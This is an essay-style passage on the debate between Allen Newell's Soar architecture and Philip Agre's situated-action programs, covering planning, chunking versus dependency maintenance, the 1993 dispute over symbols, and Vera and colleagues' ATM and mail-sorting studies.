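Newell explained orderly behaviour by an architecture that uses a person's knowledge to pursue their goals. Agre thought that most of this order arises as people deal with their surroundings. But they seem to have agreed that part of the mind is fixed. Agre distinguished an innate, unvarying architecture from the "personality" that forms within it through learning. This is close to Newell's distinction between architecture and knowledge.

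Newell thought research should begin with very short laboratory tasks, while Agre thought it should begin with everyday activity. Agre expected that as researchers understood an activity better, they would need simpler machinery to explain it.

Agre also argued that Newell and Simon's early models seemed to predict that people can solve hard letter-arithmetic puzzles in their heads, when those who solve them use scratch paper. That prediction doesn't follow, because Agre himself describes the models as having a limited short-term memory, and a model that runs out of memory would need paper too. His stronger complaint is that the models treat the paper as more short-term memory, and so leave out how people use it and why it helps.

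### Whether people plan ahead or decide moment by moment

Newell's and Agre's separate writings are closest on this question. Soar makes a new choice in every decision cycle and RA at every tick of its clock, and both let many rules contribute. Soar weighs preferences, while in RA a rule proposes an action and the program takes it unless another rule's objection stands. Rules can also object to objections. Suppose one rule objects to moving the hand left because it would knock over a tower, and another objects to moving right because it would take too long. If a third rule objects to the objection about time because it is the weaker of the two, RA moves right. Each decision holds for only one tick, so RA has to justify a longer movement again at every tick.

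One of Agre's complaints about planning programs was that they were built on the assumption that a fixed test could determine whether a goal had been achieved, but he exempted Soar from this criticism. In ordinary life, whether a goal has been achieved depends on its purpose. One coat of paint may be enough in a closet, while a kitchen needs two, and a program given only the goal of painting a wall cannot determine how many to apply. Soar can treat whether the goal has been achieved as a separate problem and set up a subgoal to solve it.

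Agre's remaining objection was to search in problem spaces. Searching through imagined moves requires a realistic model of places such as kitchens, and it solves a task in the outside world only in the sense of finding a plan that Soar predicts will work.

Vera, Lewis and Lerch (1993), in *Situated Decision-Making and Recognition-Based Learning*, described Soar in terms closer to Agre's. They wrote that no single structure in Soar corresponds to a plan, that Soar has no separate execution phase, and that it can alternate between planning and acting. They admitted that someone could build a Soar program that commits to a sequence of actions and ignores changes around it, but the architecture does not require this. How often people look ahead remains in dispute. Soar can look ahead whenever its knowledge does not settle a choice, whereas Agre considered the use of plans a fairly marginal part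 of everyday life.

### How people learn routines

Agre thought new ideas are hard to come by, so people benefit from reusing old ones automatically. RA does this through what he called dependency maintenance. His example is someone on a camping trip who works out how to flip a pancake. If they stored a snapshot of their whole state of mind, they could reuse the discovery only among pine trees and mosquitoes. A dependency record keeps only what the conclusion relied on, such as the pancake and the spatula.

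Chunking is selective in the same way, and Agre wrote that building a chunk is very similar to tracing dependencies. Both mechanisms also work without the agent trying to learn. The index of Agre's 1997 book lists chunking on pages 174 and 217–218, and dependency maintenance on two of those three pages, so he probably still connected the two ideas nine years later.

Agre's RA and Newell's Soar treat intermediate steps differently. RA keeps every step of its reasoning as a piece of simulated circuitry. The circuits all work in parallel and take almost no time, so RA gains nothing by removing any. Soar's productions take much more computing to match and fire, so a chunk leads straight from the original facts to the final result.

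Agre saw a danger in this shortcut, which a small addition to one of his examples can illustrate. While Thomas is at work, he assumes it is daytime unless he has reason to think it is night. Suppose he also concludes from this that the bank is open, and later learns that a dark window means night. In a dependency network, a dark window now cancels both "daytime" and the conclusion about the bank. But a chunk could lead directly from being at work to the bank being open, without checking the window. Agre also objected that a chunk may combine the conditions of dozens of productions, which makes it slow to match. The Soar team was considering limits on what productions could express to speed up matching.

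A chunk's variables let it apply to other blocks, whereas RA had to work out the same point again for each one. RA also performed the same actions however often it repeated a task, so practice sped it up without improving what it did. Agre attributed this to the named blocks and the complete view of the scene, which left the program nothing simple to discover. He proposed describing things by their role, as in Pengi, so that one record would fit any block without a variable. But Pengi did not learn, so neither program showed that this solution worked.

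Agre's main criticism of chunking was that, in the published examples, everything Soar learned followed from what it already knew. He granted that an overgeneral chunk might lead Soar to try something new, but he argued that Soar was not learning about the outside world.

Five years later, Vera and colleagues described a Soar model that did learn from outside. It used a simulated cash machine with a card slot, two buttons and a display, and its goal was to check an account balance. The model already knew how to read and what people generally do with slots and buttons. It learned the first step, inserting the card, as follows:

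1. On the first attempt, Soar reads the instruction to insert the card and forms a temporary description of that action. It has no operator for carrying it out, so it reaches an impasse. It works out what to do, and chunking stores a production that responds to the description.
2. If the instructions are missing next time, nothing produces the description, so the new production cannot fire. Soar guesses from what it sees. Imagining a button press brings nothing back, but imagining the card going into the slot recreates the description, and Soar recognises the right action.
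3. Chunking now stores a second production, which needs only the goal, the card and the slot. From then on, Soar inserts the card as soon as it sees the slot.

Soar never stores a list of steps or a full description of the machine. The model therefore predicts that regular users cannot recite the whole procedure, and that they would have to memorise which slot to use on a machine with several. Vera and colleagues did not test these predictions on people. The model is still an answer to Agre's complaint that Soar learned nothing new, though only for a very simple case. Its final behaviour, in which a familiar object prompts the next action, is also close to what he meant by routine.

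### What counts as a symbol

The dispute over situated action was partly about what counts as a symbol. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. A system that uses symbols must also be able to tell whether two patterns are alike and act differently depending on whether they are. Using symbols in this sense doesn't require words, awareness or a plan. For instance, the sight of a cat may create a symbol for the cat in memory, and this may prompt a symbol for petting it, which produces the movement.

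Vera and Simon concluded that the two sides were not opposed, because the programs said to work without symbols contained many of them. Pengi also has symbols by their definition, since a pattern in its circuits stands for the bee it is attacking.

Agre's thesis rejected something narrower, namely representations that give each object a name and sit in data structures that any part of a program can inspect. He called his alternative a theory of representation too, but it concerned causal links between an agent and whatever it is dealing with. *The Symbolic Worldview* (Agre, 1993) answered Vera and Simon in nine pages of the same journal issue. The title suggests that he treated their position as a general outlook and not just a technical hypothesis, which would fit his account of mentalism.

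Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, another reply in that volume, objected that "symbol system" had become too broad. The term covered vending machines, Soar, cats and people, so it could not explain how they differ or help anyone design a better robot. Clancey also rejected Newell's 1980 hypothesis that the symbols inside such a system include the ones people use in everyday life, arguing that people read the words in a journal article but not the structures in their brains. Vera and Simon had written that DNA represents information symbolically. Clancey replied that a scientist can read DNA as a code, but the organism carrying it does not. He still thought symbolic models were useful for describing patterns in behaviour, but denied that they were equivalent to the mechanism behind it.

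Clancey's first objection is a good one. If Soar and Pengi are both symbol systems, the success of symbol systems in general gives no reason to prefer Soar. The objection is weaker against Soar itself, because Newell's theory includes much more specific claims about productions, impasses and timing. It is unclear how much of Vera and Simon's definition Newell endorsed, since they acknowledged conversations with him but took sole responsibility for the paper.

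### How to test a theory of mind

Newell set out his view of science in May 1992, less than two months before he died, in an invitation to a symposium his colleagues were organising in his honour. The invitation opens the symposium's programme, Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992). He described himself as a physical scientist "by imprinting", having studied physics and grown up with a father who idolised the physical sciences. He wrote that good science consists of theories about the mechanisms by which parts of the universe behave. In his view, nobody can effectively argue that such a theory is true, and its supporters can only test it against evidence.

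Newell then wrote that the modern concern with contextualism, hermeneutics (the study of interpretation) and the social determination of meaning "has its point, but is a mere footnote" to the massive evidence for this view of science. He cited the success of modern biology as further confirmation. The passage is about science in general and names no critic of AI, but Agre had based his case partly on the traditions that Newell treated as a footnote, including Heidegger's philosophy and the sociology of everyday life. Newell also admitted that cognitive science had an immense distance to go and did not yet control its subject matter the way physics does.

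Agre agreed that engineering proposals must work. But he doubted that technical success would settle the choice between mentalism and interactionism, because each treats different activities as typical. So he also examined the tasks researchers chose. In the blocks world, for example, all the blocks look alike, so a program has to tell them apart by name, whereas a spatula or a hammer shows what it is for. Agre concluded that researchers tend to choose tasks that make their techniques look natural. Newell wanted to compare theories by how well they fit the data, but Agre thought someone also had to ask how the choice of task had shaped the data. Both men built working programs and expected to learn from what the programs could not do.

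Vera and colleagues tried to test the role of knowledge in a real workplace, a mail-sorting plant with about 3,000 employees. Supervisors there assigned workers and sorting programs to each machine, and had to find out how much mail was waiting. The researchers followed six of them through ten-hour shifts. Experienced and novice supervisors spent almost the same share of their time looking for information, about 72 per cent. But when they looked for it by talking to other supervisors, 26 per cent of the experienced group's searches concerned earlier stages of sorting, compared with 13 per cent of the novices'. Information about those stages helped the experienced supervisors predict what mail was coming.

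This difference might have come from friendships, seniority, or the particular days observed. So the researchers built a computer simulation of one night shift and gave it to nine supervisors, three in each group.

| Group | Mail that missed its deadline | Screens viewed | Average time per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, night shift | 53,000 pieces | 180 | 28.4 seconds |
| Experienced, day shift | 57,000 pieces | 236 | 28.1 seconds |
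| Novices, night shift | 153,000 pieces | 130 | 40.3 seconds |

The experienced night supervisors largely ignored the screen for city mail until 2 a.m., when it became important. The day supervisors, who did not know this pattern, checked the screen too often early on and too little later, but made up for it by searching for 25 minutes longer overall. Nobody could ask a friend for help in the simulation, so Vera and colleagues concluded that knowledge in the supervisors' heads guided their search.

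The result is suggestive at best, because each group had only three people. It also counts only against an extreme version of the situated view, in which what is inside the head does not affect behaviour. Agre did not hold that version. In his thesis he wrote that "obviously people remember things" and insisted only that researchers should not assume the memory takes the form of a model of the world. The study did not test whether the supervisors had such a model. Its authors proposed that each side take on the other's usual tasks, so situated researchers would have to explain how a system of their kind could learn to play chess.
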